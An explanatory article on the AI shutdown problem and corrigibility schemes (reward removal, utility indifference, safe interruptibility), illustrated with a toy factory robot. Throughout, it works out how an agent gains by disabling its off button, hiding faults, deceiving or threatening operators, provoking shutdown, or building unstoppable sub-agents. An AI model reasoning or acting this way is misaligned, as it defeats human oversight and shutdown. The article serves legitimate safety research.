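# Removing or expiring an AI agent's reward so that it accepts shutdown, and the sub-agent objection

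## The off-switch problem and why a reward-maximising agent resists

The off-switch problem, also called the shutdown problem, is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work, shuts down when people ask it to, and doesn't try to prevent or cause that request. This wording follows *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), which treats the problem as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists. Most authors picture the request as a button, but it can be any signal people use to tell the agent to shut down.

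The off-switch problem does not arise for most software. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. If an agent can model its off switch and act to avoid shutdown, for instance by disabling the switch or copying itself to another server, the outcome also depends on the agent's goal. An agent that maximises reward can usually expect more reward if it stays on.

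### What a reward-maximiser maximises

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns to act from a numerical score. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed, and its reward is the number it receives at each step. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 30 per cent chance of 10 units has an expected value of 3.

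The horizon and the discount factor determine how far ahead the agent counts reward. The horizon is the last step at which reward counts. Some tasks have a fixed horizon, some have none, and some end whenever the agent enters a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic.

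In this scheme, an agent that is off is in a terminal state. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a value-maximiser behaves the same way whether we model its end as a state that gives zero reward for ever or as the point where observations cease. So nobody has to program the agent to value being off at zero, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum.

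### The two-shift robot

Suppose a factory robot receives 50 units of reward for each of two shifts, with no discounting. Between the shifts, people press its off button with probability 0.4, and a robot that has been shut down receives nothing for the second shift. If the robot leaves the button working, its expected reward is 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. If it disables the button during the first shift, it loses 5 units, say because of the time this takes, but it is certain to work both shifts. Its expected reward is then 50 + 50 − 5 = 95, so a robot that maximises expected reward disables the button.

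This robot's goal includes neither survival nor the button. The possible stop reduces its expected reward by 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, so it will disable the button if doing so uses up less than 20 units. If disabling the button uses up 5 units, the robot does it whenever the chance of a request is above one in ten.

Discounting weakens the robot's reason to resist. If the second shift's reward is multiplied by γ, the robot will give up at most 20γ units, so it won't give up 5 units when γ is below 0.25. Thornley proves more generally that, under some standard assumptions about its preferences, an agent with even minimal patience will in some cases accept less at an earlier step to influence the button at a later one, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Making an agent impatient could therefore stop it resisting, but an agent that ignores the future is of little use for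 anything that takes planning.

Murphy also interprets γ as the chance that the interaction will continue past the next step. On that reading, the 0.6 in the robot's sum is a discount factor too. But γ is part of the robot's goal, while the 0.6 is a fact about the factory that the robot can change.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows the same trade in a small simulation. A learning agent, the "child", works under a supervisor, the "mother", whose requests interrupt its reward. Switching the supervisor off takes one step and frees every later step from interruption. When the agent's own reward was 6 per step, it frequently switched the supervisor off in all five training runs of each condition with a stop. In the conditions that used correction instead, the probability of this rounded to zero. The agent also earned reward for serving the supervisor's requests, and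 the paper derives that switching the supervisor off earns the agent more once that reward falls below about 0.82 of its own. A fixed reward for good behaviour therefore stops working when the agent can gain enough from its own work.

### How many goals give this reason

The usual claim is much broader than the robot case. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls a means "convergent" if it helps with a wide range of final goals, and lists self-preservation among such means. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version of the argument.

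Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that in environments with a suitable symmetry, including many where the agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent that is on can usually reach many futures, but shutting down leaves it only one. Suppose there is one off state and nine other states in which a running agent could settle, and all ten get a reward at random from the same distribution. (Here the off state has a reward of its own, unlike in the factory, where its reward is zero.) The best of the ten is an "on" state nine times out of ten, and in those cases a patient agent does better by staying on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. These results are about optimal policies,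 and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work. The results also depend on the agent being patient. At γ = 0 it compares only the states one step away, and the tendency can vanish.

Negative rewards are an exception to "almost any goal", and one that is easy to run into. Martin and colleagues show that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death, while the same agent with negative rewards seeks it. Subtracting 60 from the reward for each of the robot's shifts makes each one worth −10. Leaving the button alone then gives −10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −16, and disabling it gives −25. Making sure that the stop request comes gives −10 minus any penalty for doing so, so the robot will get itself shut down if that penalty is less than 6. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it does here because the reward for being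 off stays at zero.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a more basic objection. Money would further many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank, because the robbery would damage their other goals. Similarly, the fact that staying on helps with one goal does not show that an agent with several goals will fight to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies this point to shutdown and asks for assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight each one carries.

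The robot example illustrates this. If the robot has a second goal that subtracts 30 units whenever it interferes with its operators, disabling the button brings 65, less than the 80 from leaving it alone. But if the second shift's reward rises to 500, disabling the button is again better, by 515 to 350. The penalty protects the button only while it exceeds what the robot would otherwise gain by disabling it. Thornley doubts that anyone could currently be confident of having trained an agent to have a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for manipulations that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The argument seems to establish that agents have a reason to resist shutdown if they are patient enough and lose enough by stopping, but not how any particular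 trained system will act.

All of this assumes that the agent's goal is settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override sets an agent back whatever its goal, but concedes that override can help the agent if this assumption is dropped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims at whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's use of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. The robot never gains by disabling the switch if the person is rational, but it may gain if the person chooses erratically enough and it is already fairly sure of its plan.

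### Reward objective and world-state objective

So far "goal" has covered two different things, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes using the example of a chess program. One kind of agent maximises the reward it receives. For each action, it adds up the possible rewards r, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each state of the world and how likely that state is to deliver r. The other kind maximises a utility function u(s), which scores the state of the world s without using the reward signal. A chess program of this second kind tries to reach a winning position on the board. A reward maximiser would do just as well by tampering with its sensors so that they always report a win, a problem known as wireheading.

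Everitt and Hutter consider a single action followed by a single reward, so they need not consider what happens after the agent stops, which is the most important question for the off switch. A reward objective measures the reward the agent receives at each step up to some end point, whereas a world-state objective measures how the world turns out, regardless of who brings that about or whether the agent is still running.

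The two robots can look identical in the factory. Suppose the world-state robot cares about the factory's total output, and interfering with the button reduces that output by 5 units. Both robots then face the same trade-off if the line stands idle after a stop, but different ones if another machine takes over the second shift.

| Robot's objective | After a stop | Leave the button | Disable it |
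| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | line idle | 80 | 95 |
| Reward | another machine takes over | 80 | 95 |
| World-state | line idle | 80 | 95 |
| World-state | another machine takes over | 100 | 95 |

The reward robot disables the button whether or not it has a replacement, because it earns nothing for units that another machine makes. The world-state robot leaves the button alone as soon as it has a replacement. Bostrom makes a related point about software that can copy itself. Such an agent need not care much whether a particular copy survives, but it has reason to ensure that its goal is still pursued.

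A world-state agent therefore has no reason to resist its own shutdown if it has a replacement, but it does have a reason to make sure that a replacement exists and keeps going even when people want the work to end. An agent that pursues only reward, and whose reward ends at shutdown, has no such reason, because nothing that happens afterwards adds to its total reward.

### The five conditions for a solution

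Soares and colleagues gave the problem its standard formal statement. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts, and ideally helps with, people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and they study the shutdown button as a miniature of that larger aim. Their model has three steps. The agent acts, it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the ordinary task and another that favours shutting down, and they want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

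1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent them from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the utility function for the ordinary task.

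The two-shift robot fails the second condition. A theorem in the paper shows that an agent of this type will give up reward to make the press less likely if its total reward with a press is below a threshold. For the robot, that threshold is 87.5 units over both shifts, and a robot that people stop after the first shift gets only 50. A second theorem shows that if the reward with a press is too high, the agent will give up reward to cause the press, which violates the third condition.

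The fourth condition concerns sub-agents and successors. A sub-agent is another goal-directed system that the agent builds, copies, hires or sets running. A successor is a sub-agent, or a modified version of the agent itself, that takes over the agent's work. Suppose the robot writes control software for a second machine and leaves out any means of stopping it. When people press the button, the robot shuts down at once, but the second machine keeps working. The robot has not touched the button and has obeyed it promptly, so its conduct raises no concern under the first three conditions, but the request has failed to stop the work.

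Soares and colleagues also see a tension between the fourth and fifth conditions. Making a sub-agent obey the button takes time and effort that the agent could otherwise put into its ordinary task. They point out that an agent with no limit on this effort would spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down, but they leave open how much effort it should accept.

Later authors often treat the fourth condition separately or leave it out. Thornley's three-part definition does not include it, and Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem excludes it from its scope. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for the other four conditions and covers the fourth in an extension. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls the condition "corrigible progeny" and postpones it until after a first theorem about a single agent in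 a single round.

Nayebi also states that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions across a certain class of environments. These environments include an action that overwrites all the agent's later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn, so much of the difficulty seems to come from reward tampering, as in the chess example, rather than from the off switch. The result does not rule out more modest schemes in environments without that action. Several such schemes change the reward so that the robot no longer gains by disabling its button. The main doubt is whether they also constrain the sub-agents it might build.

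## Cutting off reward once a stop is requested

An agent that maximises reward resists being stopped because it could still earn more. The most direct remedy is reward removal, in which the agent keeps the reward it has collected when the stop request arrives but receives zero reward from then on, whatever it does.

In the two-shift factory, pressing the button cut the robot's power, so the robot could not ignore it. Suppose instead that the button only sends a message and the robot controls its own power. If its reward is unchanged, the robot can ignore the message and work both shifts for 100 units. Disabling the button would earn it only 95, so it has no reason to do that. With reward removal, the robot earns nothing by ignoring the message, so it loses as much reward from the message as it would from a power cut.

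### Breaking the tie

Removing the reward takes away the agent's reason to carry on but doesn't give it a reason to shut down. Switching itself off, standing idle and running the line all night all earn the robot zero reward, so an agent that maximises reward may do any of them. Its choice could depend on something as trivial as the order in which its program lists the options. Soares and colleagues therefore make shutting down after a press worth strictly more than anything else the agent could do. Designers can do this by adding a fixed reward for shutting down or a penalty for carrying on. The table gives the robot's reward for the second shift once the request has arrived, and then its expected total as of the first shift.

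| Scheme | Shuts down when asked | Carries on when asked | Total if it leaves the button | Total if it disables the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward unchanged | 0 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| All later reward is zero | 0 | 0 | 80 | 95 |
| Zero, plus 10 for shutting down | 10 | 0 | 84 | 95 |
| Zero, minus 10 for carrying on | 0 | −10 | 80 | 95 |

After the request, the robot earns no other reward by continuing, so even a one-unit bonus for stopping or penalty for continuing would be enough to make it stop. Without reward removal, a penalty works only while it exceeds what the robot could gain. A penalty for interfering with the button has the same weakness.

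Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, deal with this by making the shutdown instruction infinitely more important than the task. Their robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can outweigh an instruction to stop. Reward removal produces the same ordering after a stop request with ordinary finite numbers, because no task reward remains to outweigh the instruction.

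Payments and penalties require someone to define shutting down, which plain zero reward does not. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has begun constructing a building. If it stops its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, suggests an intermediate "quiescent state" before the power goes off, in which the agent's utility depends on its not doing anything that used to earn it utility. Designers would then have to list the activities that must stop, which seems easier for a factory robot than for an agent that does many kinds of work.

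The agent must also be unable to collect the same reward twice. In the forum thread *what is wrong with this approach to corrigibility*, a commenter proposes a button that rewards the agent and then sets all its future reward to zero, including any from pressing the button again. If pressing it again still earned reward, an agent that could reach the button would have a reason to stay on and keep pressing.

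### Before the request

Removing reward after a stop request doesn't change the robot's incentives during the first shift. Leaving the button working is still worth 80, and disabling it is still worth 95. A robot that disables the button in time never receives a request, so the rule never applies to it. The reward of 10 narrows the gap only slightly, because the robot expects to receive it in four cases out of ten.

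The penalty for carrying on doesn't narrow the gap, because a robot that means to comply doesn't expect to incur it. The penalty can even widen the gap if shutdowns sometimes fail. Suppose one in ten fails through no fault of the robot's, and the penalty for still running is 100. The value of leaving the button alone then falls from 80 to 80 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 76, so the robot has more to gain by making sure that nobody asks it to stop. Unless preventing the instruction also counted as disobeying it, an infinite penalty would make this worse, because any chance of a failed shutdown would outweigh the value of the whole task.

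For the robot with the message button, the scheme moves resistance from after the request to before it. That isn't clearly an improvement, because people can see that a robot is still running after it ignores a message, but one that cut a wire during the first shift looks obedient until somebody presses the button.

Whether the robot gains by cutting the button's wire depends on which event ends the reward. If it is the electrical signal from the button, cutting the wire preserves the reward. If designers could make every request count, however people expressed it, cutting the wire would bring only 45 + 0.6 × 50 = 75, less than the 80 from leaving it alone. But the robot could still gain by making people less likely to request a stop. Suppose it can give up 5 units of reward to hide a fault, lowering the chance of a request from 0.4 to 0.1. It then expects 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 90. Thornley lists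 other methods a capable agent could use, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and a decoy button. A robot that learns by trial and error doesn't need to work this out. If it blocks the button by accident and gets more reward than usual, it becomes more likely to block it again.

Thorstad doubts that the preferences an agent has before anyone asks it to stop are the ones to worry about. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. In Thorstad's model, people first announce that they want the agent to shut down, and only then does it choose whether to interfere with the button. Reward removal works well in that order, because if the announcement counts as the request, the reward is already gone and the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the factory robot can act before any announcement, and Thorstad's definition of the problem still requires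 that an agent not try to prevent requests. Thorstad expects compliance because a request is evidence of danger and because the agent may care about what people want, but neither gives a robot that cares only about its reward a reason to comply.

### How large the payment has to be

A larger reward for shutting down changes the agent's incentives before the request. Soares and colleagues analyze this in a three-step model. The agent gets utility from its ordinary task if the programmers don't press the shutdown button. If they press it, the agent shuts down and gets a fixed utility, H.

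Their first theorem compares a default action with a manipulative one that makes a press less likely but does slightly worse at the task. Let M be what the manipulative action is worth if the button stays unpressed, k how much less that is than the default, d the drop in the chance of a press, and p the chance that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway. The agent's expected gain from manipulating is

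d × (M − H) − p × k.

The agent replaces H with M in a fraction d of cases, and loses k in the cases where nobody was going to press. The smaller H is, the more the agent gains from the replacement. By the theorem, there is therefore always a value of H, M − pk/d, below which the agent does better by manipulating.

For the robot, M is 95, k is 5, d is 0.4 and p is 0.6, which gives the threshold of 87.5 mentioned earlier. The first shift has already supplied 50, so the payment for shutting down must be at least 37.5. With a payment of 30, leaving the button alone is worth 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 92. Disabling it is worth 95, so the robot still disables it.

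The second theorem covers the opposite problem, in which H is so high that the agent does worse at its task to make a press more likely. Suppose the robot can damage its own gripper at the end of the first shift, so that the operators press the button with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4. If they don't press it, the damage reduces the robot's second-shift reward by 5. Damaging the gripper is worth 50 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.9H = 54.5 + 0.9H, and it becomes the better choice once H exceeds 51.

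| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button | Disable it | Damage the gripper | Best for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 95 | 54.5 | Disable it |
| 30 | 92 | 95 | 81.5 | Disable it |
| 50 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 | Leave the button |
| 60 | 104 | 95 | 108.5 | Damage the gripper |

The damage could be worse than a broken gripper. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. The button would then cause the behaviour it is meant to stop.

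Any payment between 37.5 and 51 keeps the robot from interfering in either direction. The range is this wide only because both kinds of interference cost 5 units. If each cost 1 unit, the payment would have to lie between 47.5 and 50.2, and as the costs approach zero, the range narrows towards 50, the value of the second shift. Thornley's First Theorem covers the limiting case, in which interfering costs nothing and changes only the chance of a press. Under six conditions weaker than maximising expected utility, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

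Fixed compensation can become too small or too large if the reward changes. If a large order raises the second shift's value to 80, the robot disables the button unless the compensation is at least 67.5. If the order falls through and the shift is worth only 20, compensation of 50 gives the robot an incentive to break its gripper. The simulated "child" in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* showed the same problem. A separate family of schemes is meant to address it by adjusting the compensation to match the agent's loss.

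Designers can accidentally give the agent an incentive to seek a stop request. Many tasks give the agent a small negative reward for every step until it finishes. Reward removal replaces those negative rewards with zeros, which makes a stop request attractive in itself. Martin and colleagues similarly describe agents with negative rewards that find being off attractive.

### When avoiding the button brings a small gain

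So far, the robot has always lost something by disabling the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. The robot in its examples learns what a person wants from the person's orders, but in one case out of ten the robot's program contains a sign error. In half of those cases the error is serious, and the robot counts an outcome that loses the person 50 units as a gain of 54. This adds an expected loss of 2.5 units, more than the 2 units the person could gain at best.

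An off switch helps if the robot has to pass through the place where the switch works, which Carey calls the button state. The person can then stop a faulty robot there and expects a net gain of 0.9 units. If the robot can avoid the button state, a faulty one will, because the person might press the button. The person then expects a loss again.

Carey then tries rewarding the robot for being shut down. A reward of 100 is far too large, because even the correctly programmed robot goes to the button and shuts itself down, and the person gets nothing. The more careful version gives the robot the reward it would expect from the button state onwards if nobody stopped it. The faulty robot then expects the same reward from being shut down as from going round, so any small difference between the two routes determines which one it takes. In Carey's published version (2018), that difference is 0.01.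 If going round lowers the robot's reward by that amount, it walks up to the button and people can stop it. If going round raises the reward by that amount, the robot avoids the button and does the 50 units of damage.

A small gain from disabling the button is quite plausible, since the robot might reuse the button's parts or computing power. Suppose the payment in the factory is 50 and the robot can use the button's wiring to speed up the line very slightly. Disabling the button is now worth 100.01 and leaving it alone is worth 100, so the robot disables it.

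Raising the payment helps a little. The robot collects it only 40 per cent of the time, so the payment must rise by 2.5 units for each unit the robot gains from the wiring. But if the payment exceeds 51, the robot starts breaking its gripper, so no fixed payment keeps it from interfering once the wiring is worth more than 0.4 units. If the robot lost nothing by breaking its gripper, the ceiling would be 50, and any gain from the wiring would defeat the scheme.

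Carey concludes that an off switch shouldn't depend on designers getting the whole reward function right. Carey instead favours a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if much of its other programming is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

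## Compensating the agent for what the stop costs it

Utility indifference compensates the agent for exactly what it loses by shutting down, so that shutting down is always worth as much to it as continuing.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with a person who holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned on people. Ordinarily the AI would have to get control of the detonator before it did anything else. If it valued an explosion as highly as success, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. People could then still destroy it. Armstrong intends the method for an AI whose goals are too complicated for people to understand, since people only need access to its utility function.

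The calculation starts from a random event, such as whether a stop signal gets through, and compares possible futures that share the same history up to that point. Let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which the stop happens and U₀ the average utility of the rest. For a future ω in which the stop happens, Armstrong replaces the old utility u(ω) with

v(ω) = u(ω) − U₁ + U₀.

Futures without a stop keep their old utility. After the correction, futures with a stop average U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀, so the agent gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. Every stopped future with the same history gets the same correction, so the agent still ranks those futures as before.

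In the two-shift factory, a robot that people stop after the first shift has 50 units, and one that carries on has 100, so the correction is the difference, 50. The robot's expected total is then 50 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 100 if it leaves the button alone, and still 95 if it disables it. A fixed correction of 50 would work just as well here, but not if the second shift's value changed. The table shows the robot's expected total when the correction changes with that value.

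| Value of the second shift | Payment after a stop | Leave the button | Disable it | Damage the gripper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 130 | 125 | 125 |

The robot no longer gains by damaging its gripper to provoke a stop. With a damaged gripper it would earn 5 units less in the second shift, so its compensation is 5 units lower too.

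### One payment at the switch

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extends the idea from stopping an agent to changing its goal. In one example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It could ask a person which is right. But if it judges the results by its current values, which weight the two goals equally, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An indifferent agent would neither block nor encourage a change in its values, at least if its designers have programmed it to accept that kind of change.

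Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the payment for such a change a general form, which they call a corrective reward. Their agent should pursue an old reward function R up to time t and a new one, R′, afterwards. Just after t it receives a single extra payment,

C = V\*(R) − V(R′, π).

V\*(R) is the highest expected total the agent could still reach under the old reward, given what has happened so far. V(R′, π) is the total it expects under the new reward if it follows its own policy π. Armstrong and O'Rourke state in Theorem 17 that if the agent maximises R′ + C from the start, its policy is optimal for R up to the switch and for R′ after it.

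Suppose the factory robot makes parts in the first shift and cleans the floor in the second. If it makes parts normally, it could reach 100 units under the old reward, and it expects 30 units from cleaning. It can also use some of the first shift to move machines out of the way. This lowers its reward from making parts by 5 units but raises its cleaning reward to 60.

| First shift | Best parts total, V\*(R) | Cleaning reward, V(R′, π) | Correction, C | R′ + C |
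| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make parts normally | 100 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Move the machines | 95 | 60 | 35 | 95 |

A robot that cared only about cleaning would move the machines. With the correction, it makes parts. The proof follows the same arithmetic:

1. After the switch, the agent has already received C. Nothing it does can change that payment, so it maximises R′.
2. Before the switch, the agent expects its total under R′ plus C.
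3. C subtracts the expected total under R′, so the two cancel and only V\*(R) remains.
4. V\*(R) is highest if the agent does what is best for R up to the switch.

The fourth step includes preparing for a future that won't happen. For example, the robot would oil its machines for a second shift of making parts, even though it will spend that shift cleaning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. A human checks one in a hundred of its wristband decisions, and the robot loses a unit if the check shows that it made the wrong decision. It gains a unit for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.99 units per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. If the robot gets a corrective reward when it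 switches jobs, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and then serves whoever is wearing one.

In the theorem, the switch comes at a fixed time, but a stop request may never come, and the agent may be able to influence it. The designers must therefore give the agent the correction only if people make the request. If shutting down earns the factory robot 10 units and the lost shift was worth 50, the correction is 40.

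### Deleting the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the arrangement isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction C. Before the switch, the robot's expected total depends only on how many parts it could still make. Deleting C at the last moment changes neither that number nor how well the robot will clean afterwards, so a trivial advantage, such as freeing some memory, could be enough reason to delete it.

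Their adjustment is to subtract slightly less of the new reward:

C = V\*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′, π),

where ε is a small positive number. The agent's expected total before the switch is then V\*(R) + εV(R′, π), which gives it a small stake in the new reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect this to make C more stable, and they think the agent would probably still behave as the theorem describes.

The adjustment brings back a little of the incentive that the correction removed. With ε at 0.01, making parts is worth 100.3 and moving the machines is worth 95.6, so the robot still makes parts. But it would move the machines if doing so lost it less than 0.3 units. In the case of a stop request, the robot would slightly prefer to be off whenever shutting down earned a positive reward.

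Armstrong warned in 2010 that an agent that rewrites itself might drop its indifference if someone threatened to destroy indifferent AIs, though it would otherwise seem to have no reason to do so. It might also raise the value it places on misconduct in situations that the correction doesn't cover.

### Why the agent may not maintain its button

Soares and colleagues apply the correction to their three-step model of the shutdown button. After a press, the agent receives the utility for shutting down, plus the utility it would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. They prove that the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button and that it won't give up any task utility to change the chance of a press. They also prove that it won't give up any task utility to keep its shutdown behaviour working.

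Suppose the robot needs a good brake to stop safely, and replacing a worn one would lose it 1 unit of work. The designers assign 10 units to a stop with a good brake and −1,000 to a stop with a worn one. The correction is then 50 − 10 = 40 with a good brake and 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 with a worn one. After the correction, a stop is worth 50 to the robot in both cases, so it doesn't give up 1 unit of work to replace the brake. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the correction would grow by the same amount.

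Arbital's wiki article *Utility indifference* concludes that an agent able to rewrite itself will not keep its shutdown function, since the correction makes up for any harm from removing it. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to make the sub-agents it builds stoppable. Designers could leave future recalculations of the correction out of the agent's utility function, but then the agent wouldn't approve of its later selves using a different correction.

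Indifference doesn't solve the problem of small gains either, so the robot would still disable the button if it could use the wiring to speed up the line very slightly. The scheme seems to remove the robot's reason to resist a stop without giving it a reason to protect people's ability to stop it.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Until the agent in Soares and colleagues' model learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain they won't. Say the robot can make two small batches worth 50 units each, or one large batch that is worth 102 but leaves the factory with spoiled material if people stop it halfway. The robot chooses the large batch even if a stop is almost certain, because its compensation for being stopped will also be based on the 102.

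The agent can also exploit the fact that the compensation is averaged over the cases without a press. Suppose a customer is equally likely to confirm or cancel an order, which makes the second shift worth 80 or 20. The robot builds a small arm that presses the button only if the customer cancels. The customer has now confirmed in every case without a press, so the compensation is 80. The robot expects 50 + 80 = 130 with the arm and 100 without it. Soares and colleagues, whose example uses a coin toss, compare this to "managing the news". An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to do damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button in those cases. If people tended to shut it down after something it counted as good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency.

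Armstrong's original version avoids the trick with the arm by using a random event that the agent can't influence. Suppose the stop signal passes through a device that very occasionally blocks it. The robot's compensation is then what it would have earned if people had pressed the button in the same circumstances and the device had blocked the signal. If the customer has cancelled, the compensation is 20, so the arm gains the robot nothing. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement as the random event, partly because the calculation breaks down into zero divided by zero if the agent can work out beforehand that the stop is certain.

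But the robot now behaves as if the device will always block the signal. Suppose the device blocks one signal in a million, and someone offers the robot a bet that takes effect if people press the button. The robot wins 10 units if the device blocks the signal and loses 40 if it doesn't. The robot treats this as a certain gain of 10, so it takes the bet and even has a reason to get the button pressed. If its reward tracks the factory's earnings, the factory almost always loses 40 when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues likewise note that Armstrong's version leads agents to act on incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles.

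Designers could instead give the agent the false belief directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't influence an event, it behaves the same whether it treats the event as impossible or receives a fixed reward whenever the event happens. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues for changing the utility rather than the beliefs, because a capable AI could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and might change them back.

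Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe rewards that depend on a substitute event outside the agent's influence, such as whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default policy. The agent can't gain by rigging the answer, but the real button no longer directly controls the agent. Another version keeps the real event in control but counts reward only in cases settled by something outside the agent's influence. The concert robot would get credit for a drink only if a human had checked the customer's ID. The robot would then gain nothing from extra wristbands, but it would still serve people wearing them because a wristband would still be evidence of age. For an off switch, designers would need a similar event that the agent could neither influence nor rule out.

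### Learning as if interruptions never happened

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for similar behaviour in agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, people shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions become part of the task it is learning, which gives it more reason to stay indoors.

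They first treat an interruption as an override of the agent's own actions, making it temporarily follow a policy that people have chosen, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

In one example, an agent can earn 0.9 units per step by staying put, or 1 unit per step by taking a route on which people may interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays put. A safely interruptible agent still learns to take the route.

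The learning rule determines which of these an agent does. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the best action available next. This estimate leaves out the possibility that an override will force a worse action, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible if the agent explores enough. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is forced, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by using an action drawn from the agent's own uninterrupted policy instead. The change works like a corrective reward because it replaces the value of the forced action with the value of the one the agent would have chosen.

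Overrides can't be certain to take effect at first, because the agent needs enough room to explore, but their probability can rise towards one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether all learning methods can have the property, and name methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case.

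Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning to avoid overrides because they reduce its reward. The agent could still learn to dismantle the button if the parts bring in reward. The result also doesn't cover interruptions through the agent's surroundings, such as people carrying the robot indoors. Arbital adds that the analysis assumes agents that can't modify themselves, so it doesn't address whether a more capable agent would keep the override in its program. People may also want the agent to anticipate some interruptions. If they switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should leave its work in good order beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

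### Planning with a button that does nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes an agent indifferent to its stop button without giving it any compensating reward. The agent learns a model of the world, but it plans with a model in which pressing the button doesn't stop it. It finds the best action in this "planning world" and takes the same action in the real one. A separate rule makes it do nothing once people have pressed the real button.

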